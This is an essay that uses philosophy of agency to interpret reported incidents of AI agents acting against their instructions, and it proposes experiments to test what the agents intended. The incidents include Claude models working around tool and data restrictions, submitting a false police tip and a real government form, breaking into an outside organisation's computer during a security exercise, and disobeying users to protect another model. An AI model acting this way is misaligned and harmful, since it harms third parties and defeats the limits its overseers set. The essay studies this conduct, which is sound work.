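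List borrows the intentional stance from Dennett, but treats the success of explaining something in terms of beliefs and desires as evidence that it is an agent, not as what makes it one. He compares this to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive. On this view, a model that had beliefs wouldn't lose them if someone invented an easier way to predict its output.

His definition of an agent mentions desires but doesn't require any lasting commitment. He brings in intention to explain what it is to control an action. His intention to vote "yes" in a committee explains why he raises his arm if two things are true: he would not have raised it without the intention, and he would have raised it with the intention in other similar circumstances.

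Suppose an AI agent keeps its plans in a text file that contains the line "Get the door shut by six", and the door's motor jams. We could test whether the line keeps the agent pursuing that goal by deleting it in some runs and leaving it in others, without changing anything the agent has read about the door. If the agent tries the backup motor only when the line is there, and does so under various circumstances, then the line determines whether it pursues the goal or drops it. If it tries the backup motor in both cases, something else must keep it going, perhaps the original instructions or the model's internal activity.

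### What "unintended" means

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026, covers cases in which the company's Claude models sent sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data or tools, or exploited a software flaw. Some of the models had acted on real websites in ways Anthropic had not wanted. The word "unintended" refers to what Anthropic intended, so an action could be unintended in this sense even if the model was aiming at it. Similarly, a dog that eats the family's picnic does something its owners never intended, but it may have been trying to get the food all morning.

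In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a website where the public can send Philadelphia police information about unsolved murders. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Claude was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. Its message said that the sender might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the page hadn't described a suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Claude's instructions told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

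Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quotes the police objecting that an AI system presented made-up information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide". Judging by the transcript, Anthropic thought Claude seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though Search Engine Journal notes that the company may revise this view. Both descriptions can be correct, since Claude may have intended to complete an example form without intending to mislead the police, just as the man at the pump intended to earn his wages without intending to poison the household.

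Asking Claude would not settle the matter. Anthropic itself warned that a model's explanations alone can't reliably establish its motives, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). Rerunning the task on an offline copy of the page would be a better test. In one version, Claude's notes would record that it had already completed the example task for this page. If it then moved on, that would suggest it had originally filled in the form to complete the task. In another version, the page would mention that police had already received a misleading tip. If Claude still sent its own, that would count against the idea that it did so to mislead them. But the mention of a misleading tip might make Claude more cautious, as naming the explosive may have done with GPT-4.

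### The practice form

The clearest evidence that an agent will look for another means when one fails comes from a different case. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice version of a government form. When it failed to open, or the model accidentally closed it, the model went to the government's website and submitted the real form. This happened several times in the same evaluation.

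A program that merely carried out fixed steps would probably have stopped when the practice form failed. But submitting the real form isn't a way to fill in the practice one, so if the model was settled on anything, it must have been something broader, such as submitting a form of that kind or finishing the task. We can learn what an agent intends from the substitutes it accepts. For example, the shopper who wanted butter would not have accepted a drawing of butter.

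Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in the report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This resembles a persistent goal, but training could also have given Claude a general habit of trying something else when it gets stuck. Still, the workarounds suited the task. For example, when a university's online tool returned an error, one model found another way to run the same calculation on the university's server. A habit of finding a suitable new method for each task already does much of what Cohen and Levesque expected an intention to do.

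There is less evidence that these models' plans ruled out conflicting options. Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times, reportedly because it expected another confirmation page. If so, it was mistaken about which page was last and might still have intended to stop. But if it submitted the form again after learning that there was no further page, it would be hard to say that it intended to stop. The workarounds also suggest that the models had not adopted the restrictions as limits on their own plans, even if they could describe them correctly.

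### Giving up

An agent with a persistent goal should also be able to recognise failure. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes another incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target during a cybersecurity exercise. This made the task impossible, and the model tried to exit eight times. When it couldn't exit, it looked for other ways to complete the task and broke into an outside organisation's computer.

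The attempts to leave fit well with Cohen and Levesque's account, which allows an agent to drop a persistent goal once it believes the goal is impossible. The agent's next actions are harder to interpret. It may have come to believe it could succeed after all, or it may have continued only because the software gave it no way to stop.

The model's beliefs also affect what we can say it intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. When Anthropic questioned the model later, 79% of its answers described the outside system as a target built for the exercise, and the rest described it as a real machine that was still part of the exercise. If these answers reflect what the model believed at the time, it may have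 intended to break into the exercise's target without intending to break into a stranger's computer, much as Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta without intending to marry his mother.

But the model had briefly considered, in 1% of its blocks of reasoning, that the machine might belong to an unrelated organisation. SC Media reports that Anthropic blamed the models in these incidents for "recklessness". A person is reckless if they are aware of a risk and unreasonably take it, even if they don't intend the harm. For example, a driver who speeds past a school can be reckless while hoping that nobody steps into the road.

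Mint reports that in an incident from the same series, an unreleased model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was a real organisation. This change in behaviour is better evidence of the model's aim than a later answer from it would be. The model seems not to have been aiming to attack a real organisation, and the discovery gave it a reason to abandon the plan.

In all these cases, the model started with a task that someone else had given it. In 2026, Anthropic also described simulated tests in which models disobeyed a user's instructions to pursue a motivation of their own, such as protecting another model. To confirm such a motivation, researchers could guarantee that the other model was safe and see whether the disobedience stopped. They would also need to repeat the test with differently worded prompts, in case the model was responding to a cue in the story.

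We could test how long an agent's commitment lasts by interrupting the agent halfway through a task. We would then start a new session with its notes about what it had done and learned, but without the original instruction or any statement of the plan. In the new session, the agent might use the notes to answer questions about the task but not try to finish it. It would then have kept the information, but whatever had made it persist would have ended with the first session.
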